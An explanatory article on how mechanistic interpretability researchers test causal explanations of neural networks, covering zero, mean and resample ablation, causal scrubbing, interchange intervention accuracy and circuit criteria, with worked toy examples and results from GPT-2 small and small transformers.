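# Can accuracy under ablation validate a causal model of a neural network?

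## What is claimed, and what is measured, when a network is ablated?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers can read every number inside a network, but they lack a description short enough to understand. They therefore propose simpler explanations, such as that one part of the network detects a repeated name and a second part copies the other name to the output. To test such an explanation, they often use ablation, which means overwriting the activation of some part of the network so that it no longer carries information about the current input. They then see how the network's behaviour changes.

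If an explanation correctly identifies the parts of a network that matter, the network should work without the rest. Researchers therefore often report that a network kept, say, 90% of its accuracy after they ablated everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation. How much that figure supports the explanation depends on what was claimed and how accuracy is defined.

### The network as a graph

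Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers, the embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a shared channel that runs from the first layer to the last. In every layer, two kinds of part read the stream and add their own output to it. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, while MLP blocks (for "multilayer perceptron") transform the information at a single position. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream is then a plain sum:

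stream after layer L = embedding + (attention 1 + MLP 1) + … + (attention L + MLP L)

An activation is the value that a part of the network produces on a given input. An attention head in the ninth layer takes its input from the residual stream, to which the first eight layers have already added, so its activation depends on theirs, and overwriting an early activation can change everything downstream. Researchers therefore usually picture a network as a graph, with the parts as nodes and an arrow wherever the output of one part can reach another. A circuit is a subset of these parts and connections that someone claims produces a behaviour, and its complement is the rest of the network.

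At the end of the stream, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A language model is trained to reduce its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. The logit difference compares only two candidate tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to study GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". This task, indirect object identification, has become a standard test case. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35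 times as probable as the wrong one.

### What a causal model claims

An input-output description gives the network's answer to each question. A causal model also describes the steps in between, and therefore predicts what would happen if someone intervened on them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places such models at an intermediate, algorithmic level, above the weights and below the observable behaviour. The weights are fully known but explain nothing to a human reader.

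Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes testing explanations by swapping activations between inputs. A toy case adapted from it shows what the extra claim means. A small network receives three numbers and should answer yes if the first or the second exceeds 3. Parts A, B and C each receive the numbers, and part D combines their outputs. According to the explanation, A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D outputs "A or B". C reads the third number, which is irrelevant to the answer.

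A rival explanation is that A checks both numbers by itself and B is idle, like C. Both explanations predict the same output on every input, so running the network on ordinary inputs can't distinguish them, but an intervention can. Suppose we run the network on (5, 6, 7) but overwrite A's activation with the one it has on (1, 2, 6), where neither of the first two numbers exceeds 3. If B checks the second number, it still detects that 6 exceeds 3, and the network outputs yes. If A checks both numbers, the network outputs no.

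Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the others. In the simplest case, an intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant and lets the rest run. An explanation of a network consists of a causal model and a map from the model's variables to parts of the network. The explanation is correct to the extent that intervening on a part has the effect the model predicts for intervening on the matching variable.

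Many published explanations claim only that some set of parts causally supports a behaviour. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) distinguishes this from the stronger claim that a simpler model matches the network under corresponding interventions. "A, B and D produce the answer" is a claim of the weaker kind, and it could be true even if nobody knew what A computes.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

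To ablate C, a researcher must replace its activation with something else. Suppose C passes on the third number and the input is (5, 6, 7), so C's activation is 7. Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with C's average over the dataset, which is 4.5 if the digits 0 to 9 are equally common there. Resample ablation replaces it with C's activation on another input, such as the 4 from (8, 0, 4).

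All three erase the 7, but they leave different values in its place. The sensible reading of "this part doesn't matter" is that the part's activation carries no information relevant to the task, although later parts may still depend on its having a typical value. As Redwood Research points out, the claim can hardly mean that the activation goes unused, because then overwriting it with an enormous number should do no harm. Zero may also be far from typical. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts had come to rely on the average activation of earlier ones, so they used mean ablation instead.

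Using a mean requires choosing what to average over. Every sentence in the name task repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is half the solution. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no repetition. Researchers disagree about which kind of ablation is the fairest test.

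### Needed, or enough?

Ablating the parts that an explanation names tests whether the behaviour needs them. Sparing those parts and ablating the complement tests whether they are enough. Barez and colleagues give each test a score:

needed = 1 − (task score with the circuit ablated ÷ task score of the intact network)

enough = task score with the complement ablated ÷ task score of the intact network

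Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task has 26 attention heads. When they ablated the other heads, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, leaving 87%. They did not ablate the MLP blocks, so they tested whether the 26 heads were enough only with all of those blocks running. Later work often subtracts a baseline before calculating the percentage. For example, the faithfulness score in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) is 0% for the fully ablated network and 100% for the intact one.

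Knowing that a part is necessary doesn't tell us whether it is sufficient, or the reverse, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows with two logic gates. An AND gate requires both of its inputs, so each is necessary but neither is sufficient. An OR gate requires only one, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. The toy network behaves like an OR gate at least on (5, 6, 7), where A and B both signal yes, so ablating A alone doesn't change the output. On (8, 0, 4), only A signals yes, and the output depends on it. A part can therefore be necessary on one input and redundant on another, and an average over inputs combines the two cases.

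Real networks contain similar structures. Wang and colleagues identified a few heads that copy the right name to the output, then ablated them all at once. The logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over the copying, which researchers call self-repair. The ablated heads therefore had a needed score close to zero, even though they do the copying in the intact network.

Testing whether a circuit is sufficient can also miss part of the mechanism. If a network runs two identical circuits in parallel and either can produce the behaviour, one alone will reproduce it in full, and an explanation that omits the other will look complete. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) makes the same point about the faithfulness score, which measures how much performance a circuit can support but doesn't measure how much the intact network relies on it.

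A low score after ablating the named parts is also hard to interpret by itself, because removing any large set of parts tends to lower the score. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore compare it with the score after ablating a matched control, a random set of parts of the same number and kind.

### Three things that "accuracy" can mean

Suppose the explanation of the toy network is slightly wrong, and C does have an effect. When the third number is 9, C forces the answer to no, so the intact network gets (6, 0, 9) wrong. The table gives four inputs on which a researcher has ablated A by replacing its activation with the one from (1, 2, 6), so that A always signals no.

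| Input | Output with A ablated | Correct answer | Output of intact network | Explanation's prediction for the ablated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (8, 0, 4) | no | yes | yes | no |
| (2, 1, 3) | no | no | no | no |
| (6, 0, 9) | no | yes | no | no |
| Share equal to the output with A ablated | | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The 50% is the ablated network's task score, which would be 75% for the intact network. The 75% in the table is a different measure, agreement, which is the share of inputs on which the ablated and intact networks give the same output, right or wrong. The 100% measures whether the ablation had the effects that the explanation implied. Here the explanation implied that some answers would change, so the fall in the task score supports it.

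Papers use both "accuracy" and "faithfulness" sometimes for task performance and sometimes for agreement between a network and a causal model or circuit. Li and Subramani use "accuracy" for the share of prompts on which the ablated network's most probable token is the correct one. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses "interchange intervention accuracy" for the share of activation swaps after which the network and the causal model produce the same output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses "faithfulness" for a normalised task score, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it for agreement, measured as the divergence between the full probability distributions of network and circuit.

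The gap between task score and agreement can be wide. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, re-examined the 26-head circuit and separated out the sentences on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. Under mean ablation, the circuit had a faithfulness score of 95.6% and made the same choice as the network on 99.5% of the sentences that the network gets right. On the sentences that the network gets wrong, it made the same choice only 15.2% of the time. It gave the correct name on the rest, which raises its task score but makes it a less accurate account of what GPT-2 small does. Because the network rarely makes errors on this task, these disagreements would barely have lowered even the overall agreement rate.

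Accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of right answers, has a further weakness because it records each output only as right or wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a part can contribute a good deal to the logit difference without changing whether any answer is right, in which case accuracy would make it look unimportant. They prefer the logit difference for exploring a network but accept accuracy as a reasonable final check, since researchers often want to know whether the network answers correctly.

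### What follows from a changed or a preserved output

Suppose that, according to an explanation, C is irrelevant. If the explanation is right and ablating C only removes information, no output will change. If an output does change, either the explanation is wrong or the ablation did more than remove information, for example by giving D a value that it never receives in normal operation.

In the faulty version of the toy network, replacing C's activation on (6, 0, 9) with the 4 from (8, 0, 4) changes the answer from no to yes, which refutes the claim that C is irrelevant. Yet the ablation raises the task score from 75% to 100%, and the ablated network's answers all match the explanation's predictions, because the explanation wrongly predicts a yes on (6, 0, 9) for the intact network too. The mistake is visible only when the ablated network's answers are compared with the intact network's.

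A preserved output proves much less than a changed one. True explanations imply it, but so do many false ones, and to argue from the preserved output back to the explanation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. What the result can do is shift the odds between rivals. By Bayes' rule, the odds on one explanation against another are multiplied by the ratio

probability of a preserved output if this explanation is true ÷ probability of a preserved output if the rival is true

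One explanation of the sound version of the toy network is that A and B divide the work, and another is that A does everything. Both hold that C is irrelevant, so if ablating C preserves every answer, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, whether the test used ten inputs or ten million. Ablating A on (5, 6, 7) can distinguish the two explanations. If, allowing for some noise, the network still answers yes with probability 0.9 when A and B divide the work and 0.1 when A does everything, then observing a yes multiplies the odds in favor of divided work by nine.

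A good score therefore supports a hypothesis only to the extent that rival hypotheses would have scored badly. Redwood Research acknowledges that its own test is "not strong enough to eliminate all incorrect hypotheses". Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit for comparison, leaving out the heads that take over when others are ablated and those that push against the right answer. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the intact network's, closer than that of the full 26-head circuit. To tell the two circuits apart, they had to ablate further heads in both the circuit and the network and compare the scores. Even when those heads were picked at random, the naive circuit scored well below the network.

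## How does causal scrubbing derive a test from an explanation?

Researchers who ablate a network usually choose by hand what to overwrite and what to replace it with. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published causal scrubbing in December 2022 to automate these choices. A researcher writes the explanation in a fixed format, and an algorithm uses it to determine which activations should be interchangeable. The algorithm swaps all of them together and compares the average loss with the intact network's. The team wanted something like an automated software test that people could rerun whenever they revised an explanation.

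### Writing the explanation down

The format consists of a network graph, an interpretation graph and a correspondence between them. For the toy network, the network graph has arrows from the three numbers to A, B and C, and from those parts to D. In the smaller interpretation graph, the first number leads to a node for "the first number exceeds 3", the second number leads to a node for "the second number exceeds 3", and both nodes lead to a third node for "at least one of them does". The correspondence pairs these three nodes with A, B and D.

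A researcher marks C as irrelevant by giving it no counterpart in the interpretation graph. Connections can be irrelevant too. Every arrow in the interpretation graph must have a counterpart in the network graph, but the network graph may have extra arrows, such as the one that carries the second number to A. According to the explanation, those extra arrows carry nothing that matters.

The algorithm uses only the claim that A's activation on one input can replace its activation on another whenever the first number exceeds 3 in both inputs or in neither. The correspondence does not specify what A's activation looks like when the first number exceeds 3. It could be 1, −17, or a pattern spread over hundreds of values. Each node of the interpretation sorts the dataset into groups of equivalent inputs, and the algorithm tests whether the network's activations on inputs in the same group are interchangeable.

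The explanation has to account for an average over a dataset, usually the loss. Each input therefore includes its correct answer, and the loss calculation counts as the last step of the network graph.

Researchers may also redraw the network graph before they start, as long as the new graph gives the same result on every input in the dataset. For example, they can split the residual stream into contributions from each head, or write a head's output as a predicted value plus an error and claim that only the predicted value matters. This makes the format flexible enough for most explanations that people propose. According to *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a long draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, it also causes trouble because nobody knows how to combine two explanations that redraw the same network in incompatible ways.

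### Which swaps an explanation permits

Suppose the toy network is running on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) is also in the dataset. The first number exceeds 3 in both, so if the explanation is right, A's activation on (8, 0, 4) can replace its activation on (5, 6, 7) without harm. The same is true of D, because the answer is yes for both inputs. It isn't true of B, because the second number exceeds 3 only in (5, 6, 7). The swaps for A and D are between activations that the explanation treats as equivalent.

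The explanation also permits swaps of numbers that it treats as irrelevant. Only the first number should matter to A, so the second and third numbers that reach A can come from any other input in the dataset. The first and third numbers that reach B can also come from any input, and so can everything that reaches C. A, B and C may all receive their irrelevant numbers from different inputs at once. To keep track of this, Redwood Research redraws the network as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input.

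### The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each part, it finds every input whose activation could be substituted there and picks one of those inputs at random. One run on the toy network might go as follows.

1. It draws a reference input from the dataset, here (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is yes, and the algorithm will score the final output against that answer. It uses the reference input for nothing else except choosing what comes next.
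2. For D, it draws an input with the same value of "at least one of them exceeds 3". Any input with the answer yes will do, and it happens to draw (8, 0, 4). This input now guides every choice upstream of D.
3. For A, it draws an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) that the first number exceeds 3, such as (6, 2, 9). For B, it needs a second number that does not exceed 3, and it draws (7, 1, 5). For C, any input is allowed, and it draws (1, 9, 3).
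4. One level further up, A must keep a first number of 6, but its other two numbers come from a random input, (3, 8, 0). A therefore runs on (6, 8, 0). B keeps its second number, 1, and gets the rest from (4, 4, 2), so it runs on (4, 1, 2).
5. D runs on the three resulting activations, and the algorithm computes the loss against the answer yes.

If the explanation is right, A signals yes, B signals no, and D outputs yes. On (5, 6, 7) itself, B would have signalled yes. The change is legitimate because, according to the explanation, the output does not depend on which of the two numbers exceeds 3. The algorithm repeats the procedure for many reference inputs and averages the results.

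This procedure can distinguish two explanations that ablating C could not. Suppose A checks both numbers by itself and B is idle, but the explanation being tested falsely says that A and B divide the work. For the reference input (1, 2, 6), the right answer is no. Scrubbing gives A a first number of 3 or less but a random second number. If the digits 0 to 9 are equally common, the second number exceeds 3 six times in ten, which makes A signal yes and the output wrong. When the right answer is yes, the output is wrong about 11% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the scrubbed network gets 19.2% of its answers wrong, while the intact network gets none wrong.

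### Loss recovered

Redwood Research scores the result by comparing the scrubbed loss with both the loss of the intact network and the loss after randomly shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs.

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − intact loss)

In the toy case, the share of wrong answers can serve as the loss. It is 0 for the intact network and 0.192 for the scrubbed one. The right answer is yes for 84% of inputs and no for 16%, so shuffled outputs are wrong with probability 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.269. The false explanation recovers (0.269 − 0.192) ÷ 0.269, or 29%. The scrubbed network is still right on 81% of inputs, but shuffled outputs are already right on 73%. The reverse mistake, claiming that A does everything when A and B divide the work, also scores 29%. Each explanation would score 100% on the network it describes.

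Shuffling sets the zero point for loss recovered at a high loss, because a confident network that gives the wrong answer incurs a larger loss than if it had ignored the input and always output the base rate. The team chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses. Someone with no explanation could only propose that inputs and outputs are unrelated, which permits exactly this shuffle. Loss recovered can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and Redwood Research describes it as "not very meaningful as a fraction", though useful for comparing explanations.

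### Why make every swap at once?

Making the permitted swaps one at a time would miss failures that appear only in combination. Suppose someone claims that A and B are both irrelevant. On (5, 6, 7), either one is enough for a yes, so only overwriting both can change the answer. In the discussion under Redwood Research's post, one of the authors gave another reason for making the swaps together. The purpose was to get a single number for a whole explanation, and the author saw no simpler way than to apply every intervention at once.

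Redwood Research showed that, at every node of the interpretation graph, each combination of incoming values is as frequent under scrubbing as on ordinary inputs. In the toy case, "the first number exceeds 3 and the second does not" reaches the final node just as often as it would in the dataset. Many ways of filling the tree's copies of the input satisfy this condition, and Redwood Research proved that causal scrubbing uses the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random draw is. The copies are therefore as random, and as unrelated to one another, as the explanation allows.

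The proof also shows that the entropy of the scrubbed inputs equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus all the information that its nodes discard. A digit from 0 to 9 carries 3.3 bits of information, while the answer to "does it exceed 3?" carries just under 1. The claim that only this answer matters therefore adds about 2.4 bits of randomness for each digit it covers. The less information matters under an explanation, the more its test disrupts the inputs.

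The phrase "as random as the explanation allows" leaves a choice open, because an explanation rarely specifies whether two irrelevant inputs may come from different examples. In the algorithm, all the irrelevant inputs to a given part come from the same random example, while different parts use separately sampled examples. If every irrelevant node had its own example, the result would depend on whether an attention layer was treated as one node or as eight heads. Redwood Research regards the alternatives as reasonable tests of slightly different explanations.

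The tree makes the method computationally intensive because the algorithm visits each part once for every path from that part to the output. In a densely connected graph, the number of paths multiplies with each layer, so an interpretation with ten nodes in each of five fully connected layers has 100,000 paths. The team confirmed in the discussion under its post that, in the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

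### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each. It classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling its outputs raises the loss to 4.30.

The team had already taken this network apart by other means and believed that it performs two checks. The count check passes if the string has equal numbers of open and closed parentheses and starts with an open one. The depth check passes if no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened. The string "())(" passes the count check but fails the depth check. From this account the team drew up three claims:

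- Claim 1: three heads pass the relevant information directly to the output. Two of them, the count heads, carry the result of the count check, and the third, the depth head, carries the result of the depth check.
- Claim 2: the count heads depend only on the position of the first parenthesis. A head in the first layer has written the proportion of open parentheses there, and the embedding shows whether the string starts with an open one.
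- Claim 3: the depth head reads every position, and what matters at each is whether the depth check fails there.

To test claim 1 on a reference string, the algorithm draws four more strings. Each count head runs on a string that gives the same result as the reference on the count check. The depth head runs on a string that gives the same result as the reference on the depth check, and the rest of the network runs on a string chosen at random.

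The team's first version of claim 1 left out the requirement that the string start with an open parenthesis. The scrubbed loss was 0.52, so the loss recovered was (4.30 − 0.52) ÷ (4.30 − 0.0003), or 88%. Adding the requirement lowered the scrubbed loss to 0.30 and raised the loss recovered to 93%. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who saw only the 88% would not have known that anything was missing. The two versions of the check agree on most strings, so using the wrong one adds little to the loss.

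| Claims tested | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The score falls as the explanation becomes more specific, because a more specific explanation permits more swaps. With all three claims, a single run combines up to 51 different strings. The damage from claims 2 and 3 is roughly additive (0.53 + 0.68 = 1.21).

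The test of claim 3 is especially severe because the depth head responds to a failure at any position, and under this claim each position can come from a different string. One misleading position is enough to make the network classify a balanced string as unbalanced. In the first version of the claim, the first-layer head attends only to the current position and later ones when it computes proportions. This version recovered only 77%. The head also attends a little to earlier positions, and accounting for this raised the score to 84%.

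Redwood Research concluded that its claims were "reasonably, but not completely, accurate". The score of 72% depends a good deal on the choice of baseline. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a network that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of 0.57, less than half the loss of 1.22 that corresponds to that score.

### Induction in a two-layer network

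The second experiment began with other researchers' published explanation of induction heads. These are the attention heads responsible for a language model's tendency to predict token B after token A when B followed A earlier in the text. The team studied two induction heads in a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks.

An attention head forms a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each earlier token. It then copies information, called the value, mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. When A appears for the second time, the query of the induction head in the second layer matches the key of B, the token marked "preceded by A", and the head copies B. This amounts to three claims about the induction head: its query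 depends only on the embedding of the current token, its key only on the output of the previous-token head, and its value only on the embedding of the token it copies.

To test these claims, the team took every other input to the query, key and value from an unrelated text. It then measured the loss on web text, at tokens after which induction is often useful. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, 0% is the loss when the induction heads run entirely on the unrelated text (0.213), and 100% is the intact network's loss (0.160). The percentages in the table therefore cover a gap of only 0.053, and they can't be compared with the parenthesis checker's scores, which use a different zero point.

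| Explanation | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys depend on three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads and scrubs the fourth again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

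The claims about the key and the value hold up fairly well when tested separately, but all three claims tested together recover 35%, less than any of them does alone. When the team asked some of the researchers behind an earlier paper on induction heads to guess this figure, they came close, so specialists apparently knew that the standard account was a simplification.

The first revision accounted for the other heads in the first layer. Many of them attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads may have adapted to that. Including this average effect in the explanation raised the score to 62%, even though the first-layer attention patterns still came from the unrelated text.

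Next, the team let queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. An induction head may respond more strongly when two or three tokens in a row match an earlier passage than when only one does. This change brought the score to 76%.

The remaining problem lay partly in three first-layer heads that attend almost exclusively to copies of the current token, wherever they occur in the text. With an attention pattern from another text, these heads attend to the wrong positions. Leaving them and the previous-token head intact recovered 91%, but Chan and colleagues were dissatisfied because the explanation now specified too little about what the heads do. In the first layer, attending to an earlier copy of a token has the same effect as attending to the token itself. They therefore modelled the three heads as always attending to the current token, used the unrelated text to supply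 the difference between this approximation and the heads' real output, and scrubbed the previous-token head as before. This recovered 86%, the figure in Redwood Research's main post. They reached 89% by describing some of the previous-token head's irregular behaviour, for example around quotation marks and after the word "a".

The gain from 35% to 86% came mostly from including more information in the explanation, and the 91% version took this further. Declaring more of the network relevant can raise the score because it reduces the number of permitted swaps. If an explanation declares everything relevant, the algorithm swaps nothing and the score is 100%. A score is therefore informative only when considered together with the explanation being tested.

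### Shlegeris's reading

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later regretted that the team had presented it as a test of explanations. He now prefers to say that it computes a prediction. An explanation implies that the average loss will stay the same under all the swaps it permits, which is an unusually strong prediction. If the loss does stay the same, then that one prediction was correct.

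On this reading, passing the test does not prove that an explanation is correct, and making the full set of swaps is one of many experiments that the explanation permits. Shlegeris was unsure whether it is always the hardest to pass. He suggested that researchers could instead search the permitted swaps for the set that makes the explanation look worst.

### Limits that the authors stated

Causal scrubbing swaps two activations only if the matching node of the interpretation has exactly the same value on both inputs. This suits yes-or-no questions better than continuous quantities. If a part encodes the proportion of open parentheses, a natural test would be to swap its activations between strings with proportions of 0.50 and 0.51, but the algorithm doesn't allow that. Redwood Research considered this strictness inconsistent with its willingness to accept explanations that preserved the loss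 imperfectly. It had experimented with letting an explanation assign a probability to each swap, which allows swaps between near matches, but had not settled how to combine two such explanations.

The dataset must also contain suitable inputs. Suppose that, according to an explanation, all that matters about a text is that it has a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one text on the web fits this description, so the algorithm can only replace the text with itself, which leaves the claim untested. Generating new texts with the required names would avoid this problem. A similar problem arises when two properties always occur together in the dataset. Both then allow the same swaps, so the score is the same whichever one the network computes.

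## How do interchange interventions and circuit tests differ from causal scrubbing?

Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that an explanation says should leave the output unchanged. But the explanation also predicts that other swaps will change the output. In the toy network, only A signals yes on (8, 0, 4), so overwriting its activation with the one from (1, 2, 6) should flip the output to no. Causal scrubbing never tests this prediction, because when the right answer is yes and scrubbing gives A a first number of 3 or less, it always gives B a second number above 3.

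Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. The base is the input whose run receives the activation, and the source is the input that supplies it.

### Causal abstraction

An introduction by the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one hidden part holds the sum of the first two. On the base (1, 3, 5), that sum is 4 and the output is 9. On the source (4, 5, 6), that sum is 9. If the hypothesis is right, copying the part's activation from source to base should make the network output 9 + 5, or 14, which is the right answer to neither input. Causal scrubbing could only bring in activations from inputs whose first two numbers also add up to 4, so the expected output would always be 9. An output of 14 is also better evidence than a flip in the toy network, whose yes-or-no answer can easily match by luck.

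Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. In Geiger and colleagues' version, an alignment maps the causal model's variables to parts of the network and translates the activations of those parts into values of the variables. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the causal model.

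Like causal scrubbing, interchange interventions don't require knowing how the network encodes a variable. An activation is taken to represent whatever value the causal model gives the variable on the input that produced it. If two inputs produce the same activation but the causal model gives the variable different values on them, the alignment fails.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this on a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their causal model checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the two results. For the input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the results differ, so the answer is "false". Copying in the second pair's result from an input that ends with two triangles should change the answer to "true". Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, so each intermediate variable has 6,561 combinations of base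 and source input. There are 531,441 combinations when the two variables take their values from different sources. A network whose weights they set by hand matched the causal model on all these combinations.

They had built that network from the algorithm, so it was bound to pass. When they trained a network on the task instead, they couldn't tell from its weights whether it used the same algorithm. An earlier study by the same group had introduced distributed alignment search for this situation. The method treats a layer's activations as a point in space and learns new axes for that space, adjusting them until swapping values along some of the axes has the effects that the causal model predicts. It found axes on which the algorithm fitted the trained network. However, a pass proves less when the search has more freedom to choose how the algorithm maps onto the network.

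### Interchange intervention accuracy

Strict abstraction either holds or fails. To get a graded score, researchers usually compare only the final outputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model produce the same output.

If base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the measure is just how often the causal model's output matches the network's ordinary output. A network can get every answer right and still score below 100% when base and source differ.

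In the toy network, A checks both numbers and B is idle, but in the false explanation A checks the first number and B checks the second. When A's activation is copied from a random source input, the causal model outputs yes if the source's first number or the base's second number exceeds 3, while the network outputs yes if either of the source's first two numbers does. The outputs differ when the source's first number is 3 or less and exactly one of the two inputs' second numbers exceeds 3, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.48, or 19.2%. Interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 80.8%, and it is the same when B's activation is copied instead.

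This network got 19.2% of its answers wrong under causal scrubbing, the same error rate as under interchange interventions. That error corresponds to a loss recovered of 29%, which is measured against a baseline. Interchange intervention accuracy has no built-in baseline, so a network that ignored its input and always answered yes would score 84% against the same causal model.

Intermediate scores can also hide a pattern. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(P and Q) or R", with each of the three statements true half the time. The network reached 99.7% accuracy. They then tested whether a certain position in the seventh layer already held the final answer, and interchange intervention accuracy was about 78%. To explain the failures, they sorted the inputs into groups whose members could be swapped for one another. In most inputs from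 the group where the claim was most accurate, P and Q were not both true, so the final answer was the value of R. The position apparently carried only R, which would give 81% accuracy on random pairs, close to the measured score.

Li and colleagues ran this analysis only on inputs that the network gets right, to separate failures of the explanation from failures at the task. But such a filter can also hide failures of the explanation. In the name task, the 26-head circuit behaved differently from GPT-2 small mainly on the sentences that the network gets wrong, and the filter would have removed those sentences.

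### The circuit for the name task

Circuit tests need only a list of parts, but Wang and colleagues, who introduced the main criteria, also explained what their circuit's parts do. They proposed that GPT-2 small solves the name task in three steps: it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice ("John") and outputs the remaining one ("Mary"). They assigned the circuit's 26 heads to seven groups.

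| Group | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction heads and duplicate-token heads (two groups) | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (four) | Bring that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers (three) | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
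| Backup name movers (eight) | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |
| Negative name movers (two) | Push against the name they attend to, which lowers the task score |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. Path patching replaces a head's activation with its value on another sentence, but only along a chosen route through the network. Here, the other sentence contained three unrelated names. They also tested the heads' roles. For example, they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the output promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

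The account also predicted that repeating both names would cause errors, because the network is supposed to use repetition to rule out a name. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the network ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

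### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria to test the list of heads as a whole. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full network, and C the circuit, run with everything outside it mean-ablated. K is a set of parts from the circuit, and "∖ K" means K is also ablated.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small for every K.
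- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is some K without v for which |F(C ∖ (K and v)) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

The toy network shows why a circuit should be tested for completeness and minimality as well as faithfulness. Let F be the share of yes answers on inputs where the first two numbers both exceed 3, and suppose that an ablated part always signals no. The circuit of A and D is faithful because it answers yes every time, as the full network does. When K is A, however, ablating K lowers the circuit's F to 0%, while the full network's F stays at 100% because B still works, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B fixes this. Ablating A alone then makes no difference, but A still belongs in a minimal circuit because ablating it when B is already ablated lowers F from 100% to 0%.

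One suitable K is enough to show that a head belongs, and Wang and colleagues found one for every head, though some heads shifted the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. Completeness must hold for every K, and 26 heads have 67 million subsets. They tested ten random subsets, each group of heads in turn, and ten subsets that a search built one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the groups produced small gaps, but the search found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with the intact network's logit difference of 3.56. On the subsets found by the search, the 26-head circuit did about as badly as the naive circuit, which the random subsets had already shown to be incomplete.

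### The criteria in neuron-level work

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applies two of these criteria to single neurons inside the MLP blocks. With m as the task score and ∅ as the network with every candidate part ablated, they become

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(complement of C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

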